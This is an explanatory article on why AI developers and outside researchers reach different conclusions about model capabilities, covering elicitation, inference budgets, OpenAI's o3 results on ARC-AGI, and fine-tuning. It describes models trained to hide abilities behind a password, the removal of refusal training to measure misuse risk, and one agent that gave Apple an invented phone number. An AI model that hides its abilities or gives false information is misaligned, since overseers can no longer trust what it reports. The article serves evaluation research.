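# Access asymmetry between frontier AI labs and outside researchers in settling what models can do

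## What a capability claim says and what testing it requires

Companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, regularly announce that their models can solve a set of mathematics problems, repair faulty software or find a security hole. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, observe that decisions about funding, regulation and safety spending increasingly rest on such measurements. Access asymmetry is the difference between the tests a company can run on its own models and the tests anyone else can run on them. The company, or developer, has unreleased models, more computing power to use on each question, the means to train a model further for a particular task, and its own software to run the model in. An outsider, meaning anyone who tests a model without working for its developer or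 receiving special access from it, usually has the public version and a modest budget. Admitted evaluators are outside bodies that get more access than the public, on terms agreed with the developer.

An AI model is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method. The inference budget is the computation, tokens or money a tester uses to run a trained model on a task. A scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model that uses a scaffold's tools to pursue a goal is an agent. Fine-tuning is further training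 of an existing model on chosen examples or tasks.

Most of these definitions follow the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to write. It defines "capabilities" as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, "in specific conditions", a qualifier that is easy to overlook.

### The claim

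The conditions make up the configuration: the model version, the prompt, the tools, the scaffold, the inference budget and any fine-tuning for the task. Let s(M, c, T) be the success rate of model M in configuration c on task T. Let C(B) be the set of configurations that a budget B allows, and let θ be a threshold, say 50 per cent. Then "M can do T within B" means

max s(M, c, T) ≥ θ, with the maximum taken over every c in C(B).

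*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly counts a task as within a model's capability when the probability of success under a computational budget reaches a fixed minimum, which rules out lucky guesses. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical version from earlier work, in which a system can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". That version separates competence, having an ability, from performance, successfully displaying it on an occasion. The formula uses a search over configurations in place of the awkward notion of a program trying.

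The threshold matters because the chance of success can depend heavily on the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a model solves a problem once in fifty attempts. With a single attempt, s is 0.02. With a hundred independent attempts and a program that recognises a correct answer, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues warn that a single success may show that a task is feasible but give little idea of how a typical attempt would go. They recommend reporting success per dollar, or over many attempts, alongside the best result.

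The budget is just as much a part of the claim, and testers often leave it vague. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) looked for the usual token limits on several benchmarks and found none on the leaderboards for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, two tests of practical computer work. SWE-Bench Pro instead caps the number of turns, at 50 to 250, so the paper had to estimate a token equivalent from its own runs. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a model "can" do a task only because they have different budgets in mind. This problem became obvious with the results of OpenAI's o3 model on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

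C(B) must also exclude some configurations. One that includes the answers would score 100 per cent without demonstrating any ability, so METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models, rules out training on solutions to the test tasks. The line between ordinary preparation and coaching is harder to draw. T is usually a kind of task, and a benchmark contains only a sample of such tasks. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI testing should be based on a theory of capability, treats the step from a score to an ability as a statistical inference whose uncertainty testers should state.

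### "Can" and "cannot"

One configuration that reaches the threshold is enough to prove that a model can do a task. Proving that it cannot would require showing that every configuration in C(B) falls short, including those nobody has thought of. When a model fails a test, the result establishes only that s fell below θ in the configurations the testers ran. As Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag*, a capability claim that omits how the tester ran the model is really a claim about a testing configuration.

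A tester who can run every configuration another tester can, plus others, never finds a lower maximum, because adding a configuration either raises the best result or leaves it unchanged.

This holds for true success rates, but measured rates contain noise, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If twenty configurations each have a true success rate of 50 per cent and each is tested on 100 questions, the standard error of each score is 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the twenty scores will average about 59 per cent. To avoid this bias, evaluators following METR's guidelines tune on one set of tasks and take the final score from another. A developer that reports only its best run, on the same questions it used to choose the configuration, combines a real advantage with a spurious one due to noise.

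An invented example shows how the real advantage works. The threshold is 50 per cent, and the budget allows all three configurations.

| Configuration | Success rate | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| A: public model, plain prompt, one attempt | 20% | Developer and outsider |
| B: A plus a scaffold that runs and tests code, with a hundred times the tokens | 45% | Developer |
| C: B plus fine-tuning on similar tasks | 70% | Developer |

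The developer correctly announces that the model can do the task. The outsider runs configuration A, gets 20 per cent, and can truthfully report that result for that configuration. If the outsider then announces that the model cannot do the task, that claim is false, even though the experiment was sound. The developer could have made the same mistake. If it had stopped at configuration B, it would have measured 45 per cent and had good reason to believe in a limit that did not exist.

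The outsider might then write a better scaffold, configuration D, that works with the public model and reaches 80 per cent. The developer has run A, B and C, and the outsider has run A and D, so each has results the other lacks. This happens in practice. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of methods for drawing out hidden abilities, reports that people have found latent capabilities in models, sometimes long after release. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, lists as a hazard the possibility that someone outside the laboratory might discover a technique that needs only the public interface and substantially improves models already in use, giving users abilities that no one has tested for safety.

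The advantage of access is therefore uneven. If an outsider claims that a model cannot do something, a developer can refute the claim with one successful run, and an outsider can refute a developer's claim in the same way. The second case matters most for safety, because a developer that releases a model on the ground that it lacks some dangerous ability is relying on such a claim. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes an example from computer security. Earlier tests had found a model weak at exploiting a set of software vulnerabilities. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and the model exploited 71 per cent of them on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

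### What developers hold

Outsiders run fewer configurations for several reasons, and legal research provides a useful list of them. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines lawsuits over AI and other automated systems and identifies seven sources of asymmetry between the companies that control a system and the people challenging it. The right-hand column below applies that list to capability testing.

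| Source | What it covers | What a tester without it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, internal activations, outputs, access through a programming interface | Run the model, or alter it by fine-tuning |
| Data | Training data, human feedback, benchmark data | Find out whether test questions were in the training data |
| Documentation | Design decisions and organisational knowledge | Reconstruct the configuration behind a result |
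| Logs | Records of how the system behaves in use | See failed attempts, shortcuts and human help |
| Expertise | Skill in building and testing AI systems | Find the better configurations |
| Compute | Processing power for tests or training | Pay for large inference budgets or many runs |
| Infrastructure | Internal tools for development and analysis | Run long or numerous tests efficiently |

Cen and colleagues think expertise, compute and infrastructure deserve as much attention as the model and its data, which arguments about access tend to focus on. The definition above supports their view, because a tester with full access to a model but no money or skill still explores only a small part of C(B).

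They also argue that one kind of access can often substitute for another. For example, good documentation and enough computing power to run systematic tests may partly make up for limited access to the model. This is a sensible basis for bargaining, but documents don't let an outsider run capability tests on a model that the developer keeps to itself. Documents can also omit important details. An audit of the source code of FST, a DNA-matching program, found a design choice that neither the described method nor the documentation revealed, and that later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The audit was possible only because a court had ordered disclosure. For TrueAllele, a similar program, courts declined to compel disclosure of the source code in 21 of the 24 proceedings where the parties contested it.

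Outside researchers cannot make up for their limited access by training an equivalent model, because they cannot afford to. Bengio and colleagues report that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing power and staff. The cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. This puts independent replication out of reach, along with most scrutiny of particular technical decisions made in training. They also report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. Open projects that release their training methods have helped somewhat, but smaller organisations still lack the resources to study training as effectively as the companies can.

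Testing a finished model is far cheaper. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 to see whether an agent could build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Anthropic's test of whether agents could write a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, cost about $20,000. A university group can afford a few such runs, but not the hundreds that may be needed to find the configuration that works.

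### The elicitation gap

Elicitation means finding a configuration in which a model performs as well as it can. The elicitation gap is the difference between the result a tester gets from a model and the best result anyone could get within the budget. In the invented example, once configuration D exists, an outsider who has run only A is at least 60 points short, and the developer is at least 10 points short. These are lower bounds because nobody knows the true maximum.

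Small shortfalls in how a test is set up can add up to a large underestimate of a model's ability. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine aspects of a test, such as the reasoning setting, the tools and the scaffold. If each retains 95 per cent of what the best choice would give, and the losses multiply independently, the test captures 0.95^9, or 63 per cent, of the model's ability. At 90 per cent each, it captures 39 per cent. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that real losses are not independent, since strength in one aspect can make up for weakness in another.

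Shah and colleagues concede that "there will always be some way of improving" a model's performance on a task, so elicitation has no clear stopping point. They define its target as the score the model would reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out, rather than the maximum possible score. They consider putting in more effort than any such actor would, judge it probably too conservative, and leave open how much is appropriate. Because this uncertainty comes from a developer with every kind of access in the table, it is strong evidence that better access narrows the gap without showing anyone how wide it still is.

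METR's guidelines offer a practical rule for when to stop trying to improve a model's results. Evaluators run the model on practice tasks, read the records and sort the failures. Some failures are spurious, such as when the software cuts off the instructions or the model refuses to answer, and a small repair would help on almost any task. Others look real, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, and have no obvious remedy. Others fall in between, because a fix for one task may do harm on another. The evaluators repair every spurious failure and continue until they have dealt with all the major types, or until they have dealt with the top five causes and new ones still appear. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically.

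That declaration reflects the evaluators' beliefs, and METR called its own recommendations informed guesses. It suggested testing them afterwards by asking another team to beat the score. It also expected developers to have significantly better agents than the basic ones it supplied, with better browsing tools and more effective use of computation. An outsider could therefore follow the procedure faithfully and still stop testing too early.

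More recent guidance treats elicitation separately. The best-practice document for third-party evaluators from the international network NAAIMES (2026) includes elicitation experiments among the steps of running a test, and the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers how to test models at the upper limit of their abilities. Neither document gives researchers a way to see where that limit is. They know it only when they have set it themselves. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide an ability until a password appears, then measured how much of it each method recovered without the password. An ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that nobody knows about. In ordinary testing, the best sign of good elicitation is that the model succeeds, so when it fails, researchers lack that sign to tell them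 whether the model lacks the ability or the elicitation was poor. Sociologists of science call this circularity the experimenter's regress.

### Reproducing, repeating and checking

People who say that outsiders should "verify" a capability claim may have any of three activities in mind, and these need very different access.

Reproducing a result means running the same model in the same configuration and getting the same result. This requires access to the model and a complete account of the configuration, and even then it can fail. Cen and colleagues point out that identical inputs can produce different outcomes and that a developer may update or withdraw the model. According to work cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, random seeds, prompt formatting and even hardware can change how models rank on mathematical reasoning. A fair attempt to reproduce a result therefore compares success rates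 over many runs.

Outsiders more often repeat a test with their own setup, which is easier. They run the same task on the public model but with a different prompt, scaffold or budget. A high score supports the developer's claim, but a low score shows only that this setup did not work, so the claim may still be true.

Checking an output requires no access to the model. A mathematician can read a proof, and a programmer can run code, without knowing what produced it. A correct output shows that the problem was solved, but to credit the model, a reader also needs evidence of how the output was produced. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build an app that anyone can download from the App Store. The researchers know from the logs that a person had to step in when the agent forgot where it had stored some credentials, and that the agent gave Apple an invented phone number, but someone who only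 downloads the app cannot tell that either happened.

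## Inference budgets and the o3 results on ARC-AGI

Developers can afford more computation per test question than most outsiders can. They can use the extra computation for longer attempts, in which the model writes more reasoning or takes more steps, or for more attempts at the same question. No formula predicts how much a longer attempt will help, so testers have to measure it. The effect of more attempts follows from elementary probability.

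### Repeated attempts

In general, if a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p = 0.005, or an average of one success in 200 tries, six tries give about a 3 per cent chance of at least one success, and 1,024 tries give 99.4 per cent. On a benchmark of 100 such problems, a tester who can pay for six tries per problem should expect the model to solve about three, while one who can pay for 1,024 should expect the same model to solve about 99.

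Those 99 successes are useful only if the tester can identify a right answer among the 1,024. At p = 0.005, about five will be right and more than a thousand wrong. A programmer can run each candidate program against a set of tests, and a proof checker can reject faulty proofs. Without such a check, the tester might take the most common answer, but this fails if any wrong answer appears more often than the right one. The tester could also have a model judge the candidates, but the model makes mistakes too.

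In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much reliable feedback improves a model's score. They let models submit multiple answers to each question in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. Later submissions added 25.2 points to the score when models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. Even the smaller figure is generous, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most of their benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a medical test, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

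By the same formula, a few failures prove little. Suppose an outsider runs a model six times on a problem and it fails every time. At 95 per cent confidence, this rules out only values of p above about 0.39, the solution to (1 − p)^6 = 0.05. A model that solves the problem on one try in three would still fail all six about 9 per cent of the time. To rule out p = 0.005, the outsider would need 598 failures in a row.

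### The December 2024 test

ARC-AGI is a collection of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to test whether a system can handle problems unlike those it has seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and some rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and only an exactly correct result counts. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, describes the original set as 400 training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles and 200 private ones.

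Language models did badly on these puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. Specialised programs did better, and the top entry in a 2024 competition reached about 54 per cent on a hidden set (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*). Entrants had to run their programs on the competition's server within a time limit.

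In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize later called this version o3-preview. It ran the model at two budgets, both set by OpenAI, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results:

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Total tokens | Score |
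|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private set (100) | 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% |
| Semi-private set (100) | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation set (400) | 6 | 111 million | 82.8% |
| Public evaluation set (400) | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | 91.5% |

The semi-private results matter more because ARC Prize had never published those puzzles. It calls the set "semi-private" because it has to send the puzzles to a developer's system to test a model there. Under its *Official Testing Policy*, ARC Prize now requires developers to agree to retain none of this data, but it acknowledges that some may leak over time. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this o3 on 75 per cent of the public training set, which would be 300 puzzles, and gave no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped.

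ARC Prize also did not explain how 1,024 samples became a final answer. Chollet could only speculate about how o3 worked, and presumed that an evaluator model guided a search through possible lines of reasoning. Without that information, the remaining failures could mean that the puzzles differed greatly in difficulty, that the selection step discarded correct answers, or both. If every puzzle were equally hard and the selection perfect, a score of 75.7 per cent from six tries would imply about a 21 per cent chance of solving a puzzle on each try, and 1,024 tries would solve practically all of them. The actual score was 87.5 per cent, so at least one of the two explanations must hold.

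ARC Prize argued that computation alone could not explain the result, and that nobody could have matched it by spending more on GPT-4. Making six times as many tries can multiply a success rate by six at most, so GPT-4o's 5 per cent could have risen no higher than 30 per cent, even with perfect selection. That limit is far below 75.7 per cent, which supports part of ARC Prize's argument. However, the bound places no useful limit on 1,024 tries, and it ignores the length of each try. On the semi-private set, o3-preview used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so even the cheaper run used a great deal of computation.

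*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) objects that the 87.5 per cent is not comparable with earlier scores, because competitors had already found that a larger search budget raised performance and had used far less computation. The objection is fair if the result is read as a ranking of methods. ARC Prize reported that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could reach 81 per cent on the private set. The objection has less force against the claim that the test established, that o3-preview could solve most of these puzzles with enough computation.

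### What the runs cost

The token counts for these runs have stayed the same, but the published cost estimates have moved by a factor of ten. OpenAI had set no price for o3 when ARC Prize ran the test, so ARC Prize had to borrow one. Multiplying the semi-private token counts by each borrowed price gives the following:

| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | 6 samples | 1,024 samples | Per puzzle at 1,024 samples |
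|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $2,010 | $342,000 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | $20,100 | $3.42 million | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $2,680 | $456,000 | $4,560 |

In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, the programmer Simon Willison noted a cost of $6,677 for the six-sample run on the public puzzles, which gives the December 2024 price of $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize gave no cost for the larger runs but said they used roughly 172 times as much computation, so Willison multiplied by that factor to get a ballpark of $1.15 million for the public set. The token counts suggest about half that, because the larger public run used only 86 times as many tokens as the smaller one. For the semi-private set, the factor of 172 is about right, and *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a cost of approximately $346,000.

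In March 2025 ARC Prize began estimating o3's cost from the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, told TechCrunch that o1-pro was a closer comparison because of the amount of computation it used. TechCrunch reported that the change raised the estimate from roughly $3,000 to roughly $30,000 per puzzle. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's price, and the estimate fell by almost 87 per cent.

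One row of ARC Prize's table does not fit the latest price of $80 per million tokens. It still lists the six-sample run on the public puzzles at $66,772, or $167 per puzzle, which implies about $600 per million tokens. At $80, the run would cost $8,880, or about $22 per puzzle. The table therefore makes a public puzzle look six times as expensive as a semi-private one, although it used fewer tokens. Beger and colleagues give $200 and $20,000 per puzzle for the two budgets. The $200 matches the March 2025 price, but the $20,000 matches none of the three prices.

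ARC Prize's public leaderboard had a cost limit of $10,000, so whether o3 qualified depended on the price used. At the December 2024 price, the cheaper run, which scored 75.7 per cent, qualified for first place. At the March 2025 price, it would have cost twice the limit, but at the current price it qualifies again.

None of these estimates shows what OpenAI spent. ARC Prize's policy is to use retail prices, which include the developer's margin, because those are the prices outsiders pay. At $80 per million tokens, one sample from o3-preview would cost about $4.50. The 598 failed samples needed to rule out p = 0.005 on a single puzzle would therefore cost about $2,700. By comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 for each puzzle they solved.

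### The released model

OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize ran the new version on the same semi-private set at OpenAI's low, medium and high reasoning settings. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41 per cent at low and 53 per cent at medium. At the high setting, most requests timed out or returned nothing. The model answered 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82 per cent of those right.

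The 82 per cent score covers only 37 answers, of which about 30 were correct. The other 63 answers are missing. The score on the full set would be about 30 per cent if all the missing answers were wrong and about 93 per cent if they were all right. Both of the December scores fall inside that range.

The true score was probably well below the top of that range. ARC Prize found that the answers returned first were the most accurate, and that models also tended to fail the unanswered puzzles at lower settings. If the missing puzzles were at least as hard as the others, the score was at most about 82 per cent. ARC Prize left the high setting off its leaderboard and warned against presenting the partial figures as a result.

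The comparison is firmer at the medium setting, where the released model answered 93 of the 100 puzzles and ARC Prize marked the other seven as wrong. Even with all seven right, it would have scored 60 per cent, so it did worse than o3-preview, which scored 75.7 per cent with six samples. Whether it would also have done worse at high is unknown, because the public interface failed at that setting. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, timeouts are more common at higher reasoning levels, so money alone does not guarantee outsiders a complete test of a model at its highest level.

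According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released model was smaller and had a different architecture. It handled images as well as text and used less computation for each answer. OpenAI also said that it had not trained this version directly on ARC-AGI, although public puzzles may still have ended up in the training data. ARC Prize added that OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products.

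All of these things changed together, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed to the drop. Only OpenAI could isolate the effect of the budget by running o3-preview with the computation that the released model gets, or the effect of the ARC training by testing a copy of o3-preview without the ARC training. An outsider could try giving the released o3 as much computation as o3-preview had, but would have to guess at the match. Beger and colleagues point out that OpenAI does not disclose how many tokens its effort settings allow.

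Even a full set of experiments might not give a unique way to divide the gain between training and budget. Suppose ARC training alone adds 5 points, a larger budget alone adds 5, and the two together add 20. Ten of those points require both changes, so any split of them between training and budget is a convention. Something like this could easily have happened with o3, because training that raises p on a hard puzzle from zero to 0.005 makes almost no difference with six tries but a decisive one with 1,024.

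### Scores at different budgets

The o3 test used only two budgets, too few to show how the score varies with the number of tokens. On the semi-private set, the score rose 11.8 points when tokens increased 170-fold, an average of about 5 points per tenfold increase. Later studies measured scores at many budgets.

The broadest of these is the AISI study of repeated submissions. The researchers gave each model between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, and added earlier data from two cybersecurity tests with limits of 50 and 100 million. When a model's working memory filled up, the software replaced the older text with a summary so that the model could continue. For the five main benchmarks, the researchers compared the result at the full budget with the result at the limits that published tests usually apply:

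| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
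| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are uncertain because the reported spread is almost as large as the gains, and the FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because the usual token limits already allow much of the improvement. AISI's summary of the work, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25 per cent. The two results are compatible because they use different starting budgets. A university group that can afford only 1 million tokens would miss most of that improvement, while a tester at the top of the usual range would already have it. On HealthBench, extra tokens made almost no difference at any starting budget.

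The study also tested whether a fixed budget is better spent on one long attempt or ten shorter ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts raised the average score from 41.7 to 60.6 per cent. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent, and three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts. The results differ because splitting the budget increases the number of attempts (k) but shortens each one, which lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds (p) on problems that need long work.

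Computer security shows the largest effects. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models on two simulated networks, where an attack requires a long sequence of steps. Progress rose by roughly the same amount each time the inference budget was multiplied by a given factor, and the researchers saw no plateau. On AISI's shorter security tasks, models solved about 8 per cent only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took as many as 50 million.

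These late successes change how capable the models appear. AISI summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, which here means the length of task the model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure needs some caution, since AISI had reported in May 2026 that the longest task in this suite takes a person 12 hours, so the estimate would be an extrapolation. The direction of the change is easier to trust, because AISI found that longer tasks need more tokens, from thousands for a task that takes a person a minute to millions for one that takes an hour. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

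A low token limit can also hide progress. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large budget. Keeping the same limit from year to year is otherwise good practice, but it may lead outsiders to underestimate how fast models are improving.

Larger token budgets brought little benefit in other tests. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which one model reached its token limit on about 81 per cent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. A substantially larger budget brought only a negligible improvement, so running out of tokens is weak evidence that more tokens would have helped. The experiments used limits of 2.5 and 5 million tokens and do not exclude gains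 at the much larger budgets AISI tried.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, but on BOTS v1, a test of investigating attacks from security records, the most expensive runs did not necessarily score highest. Claude Opus 4.8 got the top score on BOTS v1 at a relatively low cost. Other agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had missed the crucial field in the data. AISI suggests that computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. This fits most of the results, but it is a weaker explanation for those on Humanity's Last Exam, where models had no tools and still gained from larger budgets.

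A higher score also does not always mean that a model has more of the ability the test was meant to measure. Beger and colleagues gave o3 a set of 480 simpler ARC-style puzzles and asked it to state the rule behind each answer. Raising the effort setting from low to medium increased its score from 68.3 to 77.1 per cent. The researchers then judged whether each stated rule was the one the puzzle's designer had intended. Their percentages imply that the share of all puzzles answered correctly with the intended rule rose only from about 49 to 53 per cent. More than half of the improvement came from correct answers whose stated rules were either wrong or shortcuts that happened to fit the examples. These figures come from one run at each setting, so the split is approximate.

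### Spending limits

Most outside testers set a limit before they start. ARC Prize allows no more than $10,000 for a run on its semi-private puzzles and uses a single run. Entries to its Kaggle competition get only $50 of computation for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Beger and colleagues lacked the resources to run each puzzle more than once in their main experiments or to include o3's high setting. AISI has a government's backing and early access to some developers' models, but it too used the 2.5-million-token limit for its earlier time-horizon estimates.

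For ARC-AGI-1, the $10,000 limit comes to $100 per puzzle, which would buy about 22 samples at the current estimate of o3-preview's price. If each sample has a 0.5 per cent chance of success (p = 0.005), the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent with 22 samples, compared with 99.4 per cent with the 1,024 that OpenAI's larger budget allowed. Some of the outside testing of the released o3 also depended on OpenAI, which ARC Prize thanked for credits that paid for additional tests. ARC Prize states in its policy that such gifts give donors no control over what it tests or publishes.

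There are good reasons to limit inference spending in a test. ARC Prize regards efficiency as part of intelligence, and a method that costs thousands of dollars per puzzle is of little practical use when a person will do the work for $5. Testing on a low budget also shows what a criminal with little money could do, though a high budget is needed to show what a government could do.

Readers can draw these distinctions only if testers publish the budget with the score. *CT0* (2026), which describes a model for computer security, criticizes some published results for leaving out the token limit, the scaffold and the sampling method. It treats the best of many attempts as a legitimate upper bound for judging risk, but argues against plotting that score beside scores from single attempts at a fixed budget.

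Outsiders can get more from a limited budget by recording when each success occurs. *Beyond Success Rate* takes completed runs and calculates what the score would have been if they had stopped earlier, so one set of runs at $10,000 also shows the results at $1,000 and $100. If the score levels off well before the limit, spending more in the same way is unlikely to help much. If it is still rising at the limit, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Nobody can yet reliably predict scores at larger budgets, and AISI lists predicting expensive results from cheap runs as an open question.

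A tester with a modest budget can still score well by using a good method for choosing among answers. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the puzzles, appeared in March 2025, and the released o3 scored below 3 per cent on it at both the low and medium settings. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes an outsider's program that generates many candidate solutions and then judges the reasoning behind them. The program solved 72.9 per cent of the semi-private puzzles at $38.99 per puzzle, or about $4,700 for the set of 120. On the same leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1 per cent at $77.16 per puzzle. The outsider's program had scored 76.1 per cent on the public puzzles, at $19.69 per puzzle. Its author attributes part of the difference to the rule against retaining data, which restricted the program's use of code-running tools on the semi-private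 set.

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are now effectively saturated, and ARC Prize has moved to ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles with interactive environments that a system must explore. But the original dispute over o3 is still unsettled, because OpenAI never made o3-preview available for anyone else to run.

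## Training for a test and seeing it in advance

Besides giving a model a larger inference budget, which doesn't change its weights, a developer can train it for a test or study the questions in advance. The published score doesn't show whether either happened. OpenAI openly trained o3 on ARC-AGI's public training puzzles. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, caused a longer dispute because OpenAI owned the questions.

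### What a developer can do with the weights

Reinforcement learning can train a model on a task without the worked examples that supervised fine-tuning uses. The model attempts each task many times, a program grades the attempts, and the algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. OpenAI (2025) used this method on a large scale to teach its o-series models to reason before they answer.

Reinforcement learning can take the place of a large inference budget. A developer can run a model many times on hard problems and train it on the rare successes until one attempt is usually enough. The developer then does the search once, during training, and the test itself appears to need little compute. This method works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because training reinforces those successes.

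Access to a model's weights also helps testers get around refusals. Developers train public models to decline some requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and a refusal counts as a failure in a capability test. A developer can test a version that never had this training, or fine-tune the refusals away. An outsider who tests the public model gets a score that reflects both what the model can do and what it refuses to do.

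Outsiders can do some of these things too:

| Method | Developer | Outsider with a paid interface | Outsider with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on worked examples | Any model, released or not | Only models the developer offers for this | Yes, given the hardware |
| Reinforce on tasks with checkable answers | Any model | A few models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini in 2025 | Yes, at greater cost |
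| Remove refusals | Any model | Rarely, because the developer can reject the training data | Yes, often cheaply |

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people judge answers with help from a language model, used the paid route. It fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 72 records of research by the study's two top performers, to see whether the model could then produce research that helped it judge answers. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model can use the altered copy but never sees the weights. An outsider can use every method in the table on an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, but the result applies to that model and is only indirect evidence about a closed one.

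Some developers have committed to fine-tuning models on the capability being tested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, quotes one policy that counts this fine-tuning as part of elicitation and ties the effort to the resources an attacker would have. The reviewers gave it 75 per cent on this point and wanted more detail, such as how much computation the fine-tuning uses.

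OpenAI went further in August 2025, when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. To estimate what a malicious user could do with the model, the company trained it to stop refusing requests, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on biology tasks and hacking challenges. The resulting model still did worse than o3 on OpenAI's risk tests. Outside researchers could repeat that experiment on gpt-oss-120b but not on o3.

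### How much fine-tuning adds

*The Elicitation Game*, the 2025 study that hid abilities behind a password, directly compared fine-tuning with prompting. Prompts alone recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task, only fine-tuning worked on the models that the researchers had made hardest to unlock. A tester who could only prompt those models would have concluded that they could not write the code.

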